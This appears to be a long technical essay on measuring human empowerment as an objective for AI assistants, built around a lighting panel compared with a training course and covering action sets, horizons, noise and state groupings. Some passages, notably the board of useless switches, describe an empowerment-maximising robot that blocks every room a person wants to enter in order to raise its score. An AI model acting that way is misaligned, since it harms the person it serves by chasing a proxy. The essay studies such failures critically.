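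The AI's own discount factor is zero in this example, so all the patience comes from the person's discount factor. An AI that cared about later times would have another reason to wait before doing anything irreversible, because the person keeps the power to choose until it acts. Too much of this extra patience would make an assistant irritating, and a designer could reduce it without changing the assumptions about how the person feels about delay.

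Heitzig and Potham call both factors normative parameters. That seems right even for γₕ, which a designer might hope to measure by watching what people give up now to have more later. An assistant that copies a smoker's measured patience will discount the smoker's later health as steeply as the smoker does today. A designer who corrects for this has to decide how patient the smoker ought to be.

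## The actions attributed to the person

If the person knows about only four of the panel's sixteen buttons, a designer could reasonably say that the panel gives them 2 bits of empowerment instead of 4. The three-month course, with 3 bits, then ranks higher. The ranking changes only because the designer now counts the buttons the person knows how to use instead of all the buttons they could physically press.

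The action set also changes how much the horizon matters. With m known buttons, the panel scores log₂ m bits, so the course matches it after log₂ m months. That is four months if all sixteen buttons count, but two if only four do.

### Which actions to count

The widest action set contains everything that is physically possible for the person. A designer could narrow it to what the person knows how to do, what they can afford, what the law allows, or what they would actually do. These sets only partly overlap, since people sometimes break the law and spend money they don't have.

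To compare them, suppose that one branch of the course charges a fee each month and the person can pay it only once. Suppose also that the law bans four of the lighting scenes because they dazzle drivers, and that the person never touches the panel but might take either branch of the course. Over three months, the scores are:

| Actions counted | Panel (bits) | Course (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | 4 | 3 |
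| Known to the person | 2 | 3 |
| Affordable | 4 | 2 |
| Lawful | 3.6 | 3 |
| What the person would do | 0 | 3 |

Because of the fee, a list of single actions isn't enough. The person can afford the expensive branch in any one month but not in two, so the list has to contain plans they can afford. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining empowerment as a maximum over a stated set of behaviours. Anyone who uses the formula has to say which behaviours are in the set.

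The last row of the table is furthest from the original idea of scoring what a person could do. Restricting the set of actions to those the person would take brings the result close to effective empowerment, though the two can still differ. For example, someone who uses two scenes, one of them 90% of the time, has 1 bit of empowerment over those scenes but only 0.47 bits of effective empowerment.

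One of the earliest empowerment experiments contained a reversal of this kind. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in the middle of a grid and calculated five-step empowerment for an agent that could see it. The cells near the box scored highest when the agent could push the box, because it could leave the box in different places, and lowest when it couldn't, because the box was in the way. The designer's choice of what the agent can do therefore determines whether standing next to the box counts as good.

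The designer of a simulated agent decides which actions it can take by writing the program. Which actions a person can take is partly a matter of fact, such as whether they can lift a particular box. It is harder to decide whether to count an action that the person could take, but only with terrible consequences.

### Actions that bring prison or ruin

Suppose that lighting a banned scene always leads to prison. If the designer removes the four banned buttons from the action set, twelve outcomes remain and the panel scores 3.58 bits. If the designer keeps the buttons and models the consequences, there are thirteen outcomes, the twelve lawful scenes and prison, and the panel scores 3.70 bits. The score is therefore higher under the threat of prison than it would be if the banned buttons didn't exist, because prison counts as one more outcome the person can reach.

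Weaker enforcement raises the score further. If the police catch half of all offenders, the panel has the equivalent of 14 outcomes, or 3.81 bits. If the penalty is a fine, all sixteen scenes remain distinct outcomes and the score returns to 4 bits. The size of the fine matters only if paying it prevents the person from doing something else within the horizon.

An assistant that maximises empowerment would still try to keep its user out of prison, since a prisoner has few options. But it would count the threat of prison as almost no loss of freedom, whereas many people would say that someone who faces prison for an action isn't really free to take it.

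Excluding unlawful actions also has a drawback. In a country that bans peaceful protest, an assistant that counts only lawful actions could remove its user's ability to protest without lowering the score. An assistant that counts every physically possible action would protect that ability, but also the ability to commit burglary. A designer who wants to protect only the ability to protest needs a view about which laws are just.

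*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham) instead measures power using a model of how the person would behave while pursuing each possible goal. The model can include habits that reflect social norms, so if someone wouldn't steal to get a car, the possibility of theft adds nothing to their power to get one. This is more realistic than a fixed list of permitted actions. It also means that someone too frightened to protest has little power to protest, which seems right, and that an assistant could raise their power by making them less afraid.

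When an action could ruin the person, Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to weigh the extra power the person has now against the power they might lose later. It would provide the means of self-harm only if it believed the person would most probably not use them that way. The dangerous action can stay in the action set, but whether the AI gives the person access to it depends on this forecast.

### Skill, disability and money

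A common simplification is to give everyone the same action set, based on what a typical adult can do. This works well for people who resemble the typical adult, but it overstates what others can do and hides the value of helping them.

If a wheelchair user's local library is at the top of a flight of steps and the action set includes climbing steps, a ramp adds no empowerment because the library already counts as reachable. An assistant choosing between a ramp and a seventeenth lighting scene would pick the scene. Likewise, paying the person's course fees would raise the course from 2 bits to 3 only if the action set reflected that they couldn't pay.

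Using the person's real abilities doesn't help if the designer treats them as permanent. Suppose an assistant could teach the person about the other twelve buttons. The lesson adds nothing to the person's measured empowerment if the action set always contains all sixteen buttons, or always contains only the four that the person knew at the start. It adds 2 bits only if the action set can grow when the person learns. Heitzig and Potham allow for this by letting the available actions depend on the state of the world, which can include the person's knowledge, health and bank balance.

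That is probably the best technical answer, but someone still has to decide how hard an action can be before it no longer counts as available. The wheelchair user might be able to get up the steps once a week, in pain and with a friend's help. The student might be able to pay a second fee by missing the rent. Measuring the pain or the missed rent more accurately wouldn't determine where to draw the line.

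It can also be unclear which abilities belong to the person. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) cite Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of their surroundings. They argue that such boundaries are arbitrary and that moving them can change important quantities. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for a wheelchair, since there are good reasons to count what someone can do with the chair they use every day, though these reasons depend on what the score is for.

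The boundary between a person's actions and a tool's matters a great deal when the tool is the assistant itself. If a designer counts the assistant's actions as the person's own, the assistant could take over all of the person's decisions without lowering the person's empowerment score.

### Fixed plans, reactive plans and skills

Under the original definition, the person commits to a whole sequence of actions and carries it out whatever happens. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) compare this to running a script and define a version in which the person chooses among policies, which are rules for responding to events along the way.

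Whether the person is assumed to follow a fixed plan or to react to what they observe can reverse a ranking. Suppose the college randomly swaps the labels on the course's two branches each month and posts a notice saying which is which. Someone who must commit to "left, right, left, left, right" in advance has no influence over their occupation, so the course scores zero. Someone who can read each notice before choosing gets the full 5 bits over five months. The panel scores 4 bits either way, so it ranks above the course if plans are fixed and below it if the person can react.

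The fixed-plan and reactive versions give the same answer in a world without chance, as Tiomkin and colleagues show. They expect the fixed-plan version to understate a person's control most when random events can push the person into something irreversible that they could avoid by paying attention, such as a fall from a windy bridge. In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues expected that including reactions would make little difference in most situations and make the calculation much harder. Both views could be right, since the 2025 experiments use environments designed to bring out the difference.

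Reactive plans usually describe people better, because people respond to what happens to them. Choosing reactive plans for that reason corrects a factual error and involves little judgment about what matters. But the designer has to get the facts about the person right. A student who can't read the notices can't react to them, and so is in the same position as one who committed to a plan in advance.

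The size of a single action also matters. A designer could treat each finger movement as an action, or treat "play a waltz" as one. Jung and colleagues build longer actions by listing every possible combination of shorter ones. This is harmless for a pendulum, but for a person it means assuming they can perform any sequence of movements their body allows.

A piano that records what someone plays can record 88³⁰ possible sequences of thirty single notes, or about 194 bits. Both the panel and the course look trivial next to that score. A beginner can physically press the keys in any of those orders, so a beginner and a concert pianist get the same score. Counting movements credits people with every skill they could ever acquire, so piano lessons add nothing. If the actions are instead the tunes someone has learned, a beginner who knows eight tunes has 3 bits.

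### Duplicate actions

Some mistakes in the action set don't change the empowerment value. If two actions have the same effects, removing one never changes the maximum, because the person can shift all of its probability to the other. A designer who isn't sure whether to list "press with the left hand" and "press with the right hand" separately can therefore list both. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut for long horizons that relies on this. In a world without chance, it keeps only one action sequence for each final state.

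Effective empowerment doesn't have this protection when the designer fixes the behaviour in advance. Suppose the person presses four buttons equally often and each lights a different scene, so both measures equal 2 bits. Someone then adds twelve more buttons that all light the first scene. If the model still has the person press every button equally often, the first scene now appears 13 times in 16, and effective empowerment falls to 0.99 bits. Empowerment stays at 2 bits, since the person can ignore the new buttons.

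Duplicate actions can also raise the score. If three buttons light one scene and a single button lights another, pressing a button at random gives 0.81 bits. Adding two more buttons for the second scene makes both scenes equally likely and gives 1 bit, even though the person can't do anything new.

In many standard examples, different actions have the same result. On Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, the 25 possible two-step sequences lead to only 13 cells, and five of them end where the agent started. Empowerment is 3.70 bits, but an agent that chose all 25 sequences equally often would have 3.54 bits. In the taxi example, picking up and dropping off do nothing unless the taxi is in the right place, so a taxi that chose its six actions at random would usually waste a third of its moves.

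Real people are unlikely to behave like this. Someone who wants the reading lamp will look for a button that lights it, however many other buttons there are. The problem comes from assuming that people act at random, and mostly disappears if the behaviour model is based on what the person is trying to achieve. Such a model also has to include how often the person fails.

### People who make mistakes

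Empowerment measures what an ideal chooser could do. An assistant that maximises it would therefore offer as many distinct options as possible, even if the person could never find the right one. Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, allows for mistakes, and they use it to calculate the best size for a menu.

In their example, the person faces k options, each of which attains a different goal. They choose an option with probability proportional to e^(b × value), where the option they want has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. A person with b = 0 chooses at random, and larger values of b mean more reliable choices. The probability of getting what they want is

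p = e^b / (e^b + k − 1).

Individual power raises this probability to a power z, adds up the results for all k goals, and takes the logarithm. A higher z gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. The score is

log₂(k pᶻ) = log₂ k + z log₂ e^b − z log₂(e^b + k − 1).

Adding an option increases the first term but makes mistakes more likely, which lowers the score through the last term. The two effects balance when the derivative with respect to k is zero, which gives

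1/k = z / (e^b + k − 1), and so k = (e^b − 1)/(z − 1).

With z = 2, the best menu has about 19 options if b = 3 and about 147 if b = 5. These numbers follow from the assumed form of the mistakes, not from observing people use menus.

They are also less cautious than they may look. At the best menu size with z = 2, the person gets what they want only about half the time. For b = 5, a menu of 147 options scores 5.2 bits and would give them the right option 50% of the time. A menu of 16 would give them the right one 91% of the time, and many people would prefer it, but it scores only 3.7 bits. Raising z to 3 would cut the best menu to about 74 options and raise the success rate to about two thirds, but someone has to choose z too.

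Mistakes can reverse the ranking of the panel and the course too. Suppose the person chooses a whole path through the course at once, as one option out of eight. With z = 2 and no discounting, the panel scores higher if b is above about 2.5. Below that, the person makes more mistakes, and the course scores higher because it has fewer options. At b = 3, the panel scores 2.39 bits and the course 2.14. If the person instead chooses one branch at a time, with the same b for each choice, the course scores 2.58, so the ranking can also depend on what the designer counts as a single choice.

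### Whether reliability is a fact about the person

In a narrow task, an experimenter can measure b by asking the person to light a particular scene and counting how often they succeed. Someone who gets it right nine times in ten on a sixteen-button panel has a b of about 4.9. Heitzig and Potham suggest that b could vary with the situation and that an AI could estimate it from observations. The AI would then have a reason to prefer situations in which the person chooses well, for example when they are rested.

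The measurement works because the experimenter knows which scene the person is trying to light. Outside the laboratory, an observer has to infer both the goal and the mistakes from the same behaviour. A man who leaves a secure job to paint might want security and be choosing badly, which would give him a low b, or want to paint and be choosing well, which would give him a high b. Abel and colleagues' paper on agency describes a general form of this problem, in which behaviour observed without intervention doesn't determine the goals behind it, so an observer needs some further principle to choose among them.

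Asking the man what he wants would help, but an assistant that regards him as unreliable may also distrust his answer. It has to decide how much weight to give what he says about himself, so b is partly a judgment about how much to trust him.

With z = 2, an assistant that estimates b at 5 would offer him 147 options, while one that estimates it at 1 would offer him two. An estimate that is too low could be hard to correct, because a man who only ever sees two options has little chance to show that he could handle more. An estimate that is too high should be easier to discover, because a large menu gives him many chances to make mistakes.

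### Learning the action set from behaviour

For many everyday actions, an assistant can learn what its user can do by watching them, and a designer might therefore argue that most of these questions are empirical. After a few weeks in the house, an assistant would have seen which buttons the person uses and whether they can manage the stairs. Some assistants, such as the one in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, already learn from records of what people have done.

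The approach fails for options the person has never been offered. If nobody told them about the training course, the record shows that they never took it. The record would look the same if they had turned it down, couldn't afford it, or thought it wasn't meant for people like them. An assistant should probably respond differently in each case, but if it learns the action set from the record alone, it will leave the course out every time. It will then have no reason to tell the person about the course, and their continued absence will seem to confirm that the assistant was right.

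A programmer can make the same mistake by accident when using standard software. Salge and colleagues warn that in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. If the programmer sets the starting probabilities from the person's recorded habits, the result will look like ordinary empowerment but cover only actions the person has already taken.

More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that logs can show how often people attain the goals they pursue, but not how well they would have done with goals they never pursued. To find out, someone has to intervene, for instance by offering the course and seeing what happens. This is easy with a lighting scene but much harder with a career, because a person can try only a few, and each attempt changes what they can do next.

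The assistant could instead look at other people who were offered the course, but then someone has to decide which people are similar enough. Perhaps almost nobody with the same income enrolled, which suggests that the course isn't a real option for this person, while half of those with the same school grades did, which suggests that it is. Both figures could be accurate. Comparing by income builds the person's lack of money into the estimate of what they can do, whereas comparing by grades treats it as an obstacle that the assistant might help to remove.

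## Which states of the world count as different

Whether the lighting panel or the three-month training course scores higher depends on which differences between outcomes count, even when the person, the home and the college stay the same. If only the person's occupation counts, the panel scores 0 bits and the course scores 3. If only the lighting counts, the panel scores 4 bits and the course scores 0. The panel's usual lead at three months, 4 bits to 3, comes from counting both kinds of difference and weighting every distinct outcome equally.

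### What merging does to a score

A state grouping is a rule f that gives each state s a label f(s). States with the same label count as one outcome. Since the label depends only on the state, it can't contain more information about the person's actions than the state does:

I(A; f(S)) ≤ I(A; S).

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds for every pattern of behaviour, so merging states never raises empowerment or effective empowerment.

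How far the score falls depends on the option. In a world without chance, an option that leads to M states, which the rule sorts into K groups, loses log₂(M/K) bits. Merging similar scenes lowers the panel's score and leaves the course's alone, while merging related occupations does the opposite. After three months the scores are:

| What counts as a different outcome | Panel (bits) | Course (bits) |
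|---|---|---|
| Every scene and every occupation | 4 | 3 |
| Four levels of brightness, and every occupation | 2 | 3 |
| Every scene, and two fields of work | 4 | 1 |
| Occupation only | 0 | 3 |
| Lighting only | 4 | 0 |

The panel leads the full course only if the rule separates more than eight kinds of lighting.

A designer free to pick any rule could get almost any ranking. Suppose the rule separates only candlelight from everything else. The panel then scores 1 bit, because the person can have candlelight or not, and the course scores 0. A rule that separates only "nurse" from everything else puts the course ahead. In a world without chance, a designer can put either of two options ahead in this way, as long as each offers a choice and can lead somewhere the other can't. The reason for rejecting the candlelight rule, which nobody would seriously propose, has to come from outside the formula.

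Merging states does not always lower the capacity. On the faulty panel, where each button lights either its own scene or the next one, a designer could group the sixteen scenes into eight neighbouring pairs. The capacity stays at 3 bits, because the person can still choose any pair reliably. On a working panel, the same grouping lowers the capacity from 4 bits to 3. An assistant that used this grouping would therefore have no reason to repair the fault.

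### Forms the choice takes

Designers rarely write down a rule for grouping states. More often, they settle it when they choose which variables to include in a model. For example, a home assistant whose model covers only lamps, doors and heating treats states that differ only in a person's occupation as the same.

In their experiment with a box on a grid, Klyubin and colleagues also tried an agent that could push the box but not sense it. Standing near the box then no longer raised the agent's empowerment, which was the same in every cell. The agent could still move the box, but arrangements that differed only in the box's position no longer counted as different. If the box was fixed in place, sensing it did not change empowerment, because in a deterministic world a variable that nobody can affect adds no outcomes.

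When outcomes are partly random, counting even a variable the person can't control can raise the score. Suppose the faulty panel has a warning lamp that shows whether it has just slipped to the next scene. The scene and the lamp together reveal which button the person pressed, so counting the lamp raises the score from 3 bits to 4, although the person has no more control over their lighting than before.

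For continuous quantities, the designer has to choose a resolution. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line by 0.2 at a time, in a model that rounds positions to whole numbers. From 1.0 it can reach only positions that round to 1. From 1.5 it can reach positions that round to 1 or to 2, so it seems to have more influence there, although the line is the same everywhere. They call this difference an artefact unless the rounding matches what the agent can sense.

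Unlike correcting an artefact like this, choosing the step size can involve a judgment about what matters. Suppose an assistant can give someone control over their income in one of two years. They could earn anything from $10,000 to $20,000 in a lean year, or from $60,000 to $100,000 in a good year. In steps of $1,000, the lean year offers 10 outcomes and the good year 40. In steps of 5%, the lean year offers about 14 and the good year about 10. The natural reason for using percentages is that an extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who has little.

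Noise works like a grouping without sharp edges, since outcomes that lie closer together than the noise are hard to tell apart. For one control with normally distributed noise, the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + h²P/N),

where h is how far the result moves per unit of effort, P is the limit on average squared effort, and N is the variance of the noise. Compare one lever with h = 3 to a pair of levers that have h = 2, act on separate things and share the same effort limit of 1. If the noise variance is 2, the single lever leads by 1.23 bits to 1.00. If it is 0.25, the pair leads by 3.17 bits to 2.60.

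This is the same effect as the inversion in Salge and colleagues' pendulum. The formula depends only on the ratio of power to noise, so lowering the noise is equivalent to raising the power. An engineer can measure real noise, but a modeller who adds noise just to keep the scores finite has nothing to measure.

When a machine observes the world through a camera, a neural network can group states by compressing each image into a short list of numbers. States that differ only in details lost in the compression then count as the same.

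### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how badly empowerment can go wrong when trivial differences count. In their example, a person stands in a hub connected to several rooms, and each of their possible goals is to enter a particular room. There is also a board of on-off switches that affects nothing else. At each step, the person can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. A robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

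The worked case has four rooms, seven switches and three steps, and it counts whole paths instead of final states. With the board on, the person can flip one of the seven switches or change nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of the four rooms at any step and must then stay there, or can remain in the hub throughout, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or about 3.70 bits.

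A robot that maximises empowerment therefore turns on the board, and the person can't achieve any of their goals. If it had opened the rooms, they could have achieved whichever goal they had, with certainty.

The gap between the two scores can grow without limit. With N rooms, m switches and T steps, the board scores T log₂(m + 1) bits and the open rooms score log₂(NT + 1). Adding switches raises only the board's score. Adding steps raises the board's score linearly and the open rooms' score logarithmically. With ten steps instead of three, the board scores 30 bits and the open rooms 5.4. With three steps and 1,023 switches, the board scores 30 bits and the open rooms 3.7.

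The board is ahead at every horizon if there is at least one more switch than there are rooms, because then

(m + 1)ᵀ ≥ (N + 2)ᵀ ≥ 1 + T(N + 1) > NT + 1.

The middle step uses Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + x)ᵀ ≥ 1 + Tx, where x is positive and T is a whole number.

The gap is smaller but remains if only the final state counts, rather than the whole path. The person can then leave the board in any pattern with at most three switches flipped, which gives 64 patterns, or 6 bits. With the rooms open, there are five final locations, or 2.32 bits. At longer horizons, adding steps no longer widens the gap much because the board has only 2⁷ = 128 patterns, but adding switches still does.

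The person could use the switches to tell the robot which room they want, but this can't justify a score of 9, because 2 bits are enough to name one of four rooms. The robot in this example also keeps the rooms blocked whatever the person signals.

Counting only the person's final location fixes the problem, since the board then scores 0 bits and the open rooms 2.32. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the switches to dust, because people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle lies. However, the switches are useless only under the example's assumption about what the person might want. Someone who wanted to make a pattern on the board would value its 9 bits, so ignoring the board comes close to ruling out that goal.

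### The ugly duckling theorem

A designer who tries to avoid this by merging states that are nearly alike and separating those that are very different needs a measure of similarity. A theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 shows that logic alone doesn't supply one.

Suppose there are n things, and a predicate is any property that each of them either has or lacks. Each predicate corresponds to the set of things that have it, and there are 2ⁿ such sets, including the empty set and the set of all n things. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) states that exactly 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of any two given things. This is because a set that contains both can include or leave out each of the other n − 2. This number is the same for every pair, so if similarity means the number of shared properties, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

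For example, consider a softly lit home, the same home lit very slightly more softly, and the same home after its owner has become a nurse. Of the eight possible predicates, exactly two are true of both the first and second homes, and the same number are true of both the first and third. One of the predicates shared by the first and third is the property of being either the first home or the third. Most people would dismiss that property as made up, but the theorem applies only if nobody is allowed to dismiss it.

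In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped the ugly duckling theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. On a common reading, something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so you can't tell from the evidence alone whether to expect the next one to be green or grue. In both cases, the conclusion depends on which predicates you start with.

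So anyone who merges "similar" states has given some properties more weight than others. Some choices of weights may still be better than others, and the reason for a choice can be factual rather than a value judgment. A chemist, for example, groups samples by composition because composition predicts how they will react. The theorem also doesn't apply to a rule that merges nothing, since that rule doesn't use similarity.

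Imafuku avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving more weight to properties that a short computer program can specify. A program of length L gets the weight e^(−βL), where β is a number that someone chooses. If β is large, the shortest program gets almost all the weight. As β approaches zero, all programs count almost equally and the differences in similarity disappear again.

Someone must choose β and a programming language, and even then the length of a description is a poor guide to how much a change matters in a person's life. Changing one digit of a prescription takes far fewer symbols to describe than thoroughly reshuffling a bookshelf, but it can matter more. Imafuku studied similarity in general and made no claim about people's interests.

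*Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013), a survey of ways to measure similarity, suggests that comparing people's mental representations of things, instead of the things themselves, removes the philosophical worry. A representation has a limited number of features, and the person has already given some of them more weight. This is a good reason to look for a grouping in what people perceive or how they talk.

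### The person's own senses

The original definition of empowerment counts only differences that the agent can sense. This works well for lighting. If two scenes look the same to someone, there is little point in protecting their choice between them, and a blind person's score would reflect how little the lighting panel offers them. Psychologists can test what a person perceives, so this part of deciding which states count as different is factual.

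Perception doesn't divide states neatly into groups, because someone may be unable to tell scene 5 from scene 6, or 6 from 7, yet easily tell 5 from 7. A designer can deal with this by treating the confusion as noise, as with the faulty panel.

Deciding what counts as sensing is harder. People feel their finger on a button and remember pressing it. As Salge and colleagues point out, an agent that senses all its past actions can tell every sequence of actions apart. On that basis, three months of pressing buttons gives 12 bits, even if somebody has disconnected the panel from the lamps. A designer would have to exclude touch and memory here. The obvious reason is that people press the buttons to change the lighting, so the exclusion depends on what the person is trying to do.

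Grouping states by what a person can sense favours whatever is visible and immediate. It gives little weight to high blood pressure without symptoms, or to a leaked medical record whose effects appear only after the horizon. The fact that a person can't sense something doesn't explain why it shouldn't count. Parents often care what happens to their children after their own death, though they will never perceive it.

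Adding sensors can also raise an empowerment score, since finer distinctions never lower it. When Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to find the sensor layouts that gave an agent the most empowerment, they subtracted a small penalty for each sensor to avoid degenerate solutions. Without a similar penalty, an assistant could keep raising its user's score by installing more gauges. The best layout also depended on where the agent was. Near a central landmark, its sensors identified the landmark's location, but far away they gave only a direction. Choosing sensors to maximize empowerment would therefore group states differently in different places, and a fair comparison between two places needs the same grouping in both.

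### Distinctions people draw in language

A designer could instead count two states as different when people have different words for them. Words partly reflect what many speakers found worth distinguishing. People have the words "employed" and "unemployed", but no word for each position of a dust particle. This grouping would ignore most of the trivial differences that a physical description includes.

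It would also favour whatever people have already named. The company that makes the panel could call its scenes "Harvest", "Lagoon" and so on, and all sixteen would count. If most people called all eight graduates of the course "technicians", the course would score zero. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, so a Russian speaker's panel might offer more outcomes than an English speaker's.

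The designer also has to limit how long a description can be. Without a limit, "the lamp at 41% brightness" and "the lamp at 42%" are different descriptions, so almost every state counts as different. If descriptions can only be single words, a children's nurse and a surgical nurse count as the same. Data on how often people use each phrase would help, but the designer would still have to choose the cut-off.

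Which words people use is a fact, and those words reflect many people's judgments, which is an advantage over relying on one designer's opinion. But these are still judgments about what is worth distinguishing, and a particular person may not share them. Someone who has spent years trying to move from one kind of nursing to another will not regard the two as the same just because they share a name. Relying on words is also awkward for a measure that appealed to Salge and Polani partly because a robot and a human could use it without a common language.

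### Features a network learns

In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) trained neural networks to compress 64-by-64-pixel images into short lists of numbers. The training penalised errors in rebuilding the image, rebuilding the agent's sequence of actions, and predicting the numbers that would follow those actions. The researchers then assumed equal noise in every number and calculated the capacity.

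For a simulated pendulum, the resulting map of empowerment broadly matched one that earlier researchers had calculated from the known equations. In a second test, a ball could reach its goal through a narrow tunnel or a wider one further away, and empowerment was lower in the tunnels than in the open. These checks are sensible, but they work because the researchers already knew roughly what the answer should look like, and nobody has such a map for a person's life.

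A penalty for pixel errors gives the most weight to whatever fills most of the picture. In images from a living-room camera, a new lighting scene changes almost every pixel, while a new occupation might change only the uniform hanging by the door. A network trained with this penalty would record the lighting in detail and might discard the uniform. Its grouping of states would therefore be close to "lighting only", under which the panel scores 4 bits and the course 0.

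The assumed noise also affects which states count as different. If training happens to spread one of the numbers over a wide range, more differences in that number exceed the noise and count as separate outcomes.

Nobody picks the features by hand, but someone picks the images and the errors to penalise. Facts alone can justify those choices for a pendulum, because the features need only predict how it moves. They aren't enough for a person, because a feature can be easy to see and predict without being important. A network trained on people's judgments of which outcomes differ would probably do better, but its grouping would be no more neutral than those judgments.

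### The finest physical description

A designer who merges no states can seem to avoid making a choice, because physics would determine which states are distinct and the designer would count them all. The total would be enormous but finite, because real systems contain noise.

Saying that the panel's earlier scenes leave no trace already treats different states as the same, because scenes differ in how much electricity they use and which bulbs they wear out. If every physical trace counts, each sequence of choices could end in a different state. The panel would then lead at every horizon, as it does when whole paths count.

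Trivial things can also outweigh both options. Someone with a notepad can write any of 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, a choice that amounts to 47 bits. Political philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to count a person's freedoms.

Ji and colleagues proved a general version for continuous worlds. Suppose the value of a position changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a person can reliably reach K distinct positions, all within a distance ε of some point, the values of those positions differ by at most 2Lε, but the choice among them gives log₂ K bits of empowerment. With fine enough control, K can grow without limit while ε shrinks towards zero, so the person's empowerment becomes unlimited even though they gain almost nothing by choosing one position over another.

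Tiny differences sometimes matter a great deal. A hand one millimetre from a live wire is in a very different position from a hand touching it, and a coarse grouping might treat the two as the same state. This is a fair objection to coarse groupings. But the finest description gives that millimetre no more weight than any other, so an assistant could give it up for a slightly better view of the dust.

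At the extreme, the description records a different outcome for every sequence of actions. Empowerment then equals the logarithm of the number of sequences wherever the person is, so it no longer distinguishes between situations. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who know everything and can do anything find no situation better than another. They conclude that an agent needs limits on what it senses and does, and describe how to choose those limits as an open research question.

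Physics determines which states are distinct, at least when they differ by more than the noise, but that is no reason to think that each distinction is worth the same to a person. An assistant that counts all distinctions equally gives the most weight to whatever can be arranged in the most ways.

### Whether a person's agency supplies the grouping

Perhaps an assistant could find the right grouping by studying what the person is trying to control, and then count only differences in that. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. On the account they use, an agent is separate from its surroundings, originates its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts to what happens. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these conditions.

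An observer could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that temperature as its goal, or as having no goal. Similarly, a machine that follows a fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The argument about the source of action bears most directly on state groupings. To decide whether a system originates its own actions, an observer needs a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables the model includes. A list of variables is already a state grouping. The assistant can find a person who controls their lighting if its model includes lamps but not jobs, or a person who is building a career if it includes jobs but not lamps. So the assistant would already need a grouping before it could look for one.

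Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but needing a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet nobody thinks it is a matter of taste, and physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another. Scores can't be converted between state groupings in this way. If you know only that the panel scores 0 bits and the course scores 3 when states are grouped by occupation, you can't work out their scores when states are grouped by lighting.

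Their paper leaves open how to choose a frame. They mention one possibility from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so is useful, such as for predicting its behaviour. An assistant could apply this idea by keeping the variables that best predict its user's behaviour, and which variables those are would be a matter of fact. This method would also favour habits, because a user who adjusts the lights every evening provides hundreds of observations a year, but a single career change provides only one.

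## What counting options assumes about people's goals

Counting the outcomes a person can reach doesn't require knowing what the person wants. In a world without chance, though, it gives the same ranking as assuming that every outcome is equally likely to be their goal.

Suppose a state grouping separates M outcomes in all, and an option lets the person reach K of them. Someone then picks one of the M outcomes at random, each with probability 1/M, and makes it the person's goal. The person can attain the goal if it is one of the K within reach, so

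chance that the person can attain the goal = K/M

empowerment = log₂ K = log₂ M + log₂ (chance that the person can attain the goal).

A goal prior weights each possible goal by how likely or important it is. Since M is the same for every option, the option with the most empowerment also has the best chance. Ranking options by empowerment is therefore the same as ranking them by attainable goals under a uniform goal prior, and the state grouping determines which goals receive equal weight.

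### The panel and the course as lists of goals

Suppose the person's home starts unlit and the course doesn't lead to their present occupation. Over three months, the panel can lead to sixteen outcomes and the course to eight others. If each of these 24 outcomes is equally likely to be the person's goal, the chance is two in three that they want a lighting scene and one in three that they want a new occupation. Scoring the panel at 4 bits and the course at 3 is equivalent to making that assumption.

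Merging states changes the list of goals, and the chances change with it:

| What counts as a different outcome | Goals on the list | Chance with the panel | Chance with the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scene and every occupation | 24 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Four levels of brightness, and every occupation | 12 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Every scene, and two fields of work | 18 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Occupation only | 9 | 1/9 | 8/9 |
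| Lighting only | 17 | 16/17 | 1/17 |

In the "occupation only" row, the panel still has a chance of 1/9 because the person might want to keep their present occupation. Adding outcomes that neither option reaches, such as living abroad, lowers both chances by the same factor and so can't change the ranking.

The equivalence also shows how much more an occupation would have to count than a lighting scene for the ranking to change. If each occupation has w times the weight of each scene, the panel puts a total weight of 16 within reach and the course puts 8w, so the course ranks first when w is greater than 2. Anyone who ranks the panel first at three months therefore values an occupation at less than two lighting scenes, which few people would accept if asked directly.

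The other two settings determine which goals on the list the person can attain. The horizon works as a deadline, so if it is set to three months, an occupation that takes four months to reach counts as unattainable. The action set determines what the person can do to meet the deadline.

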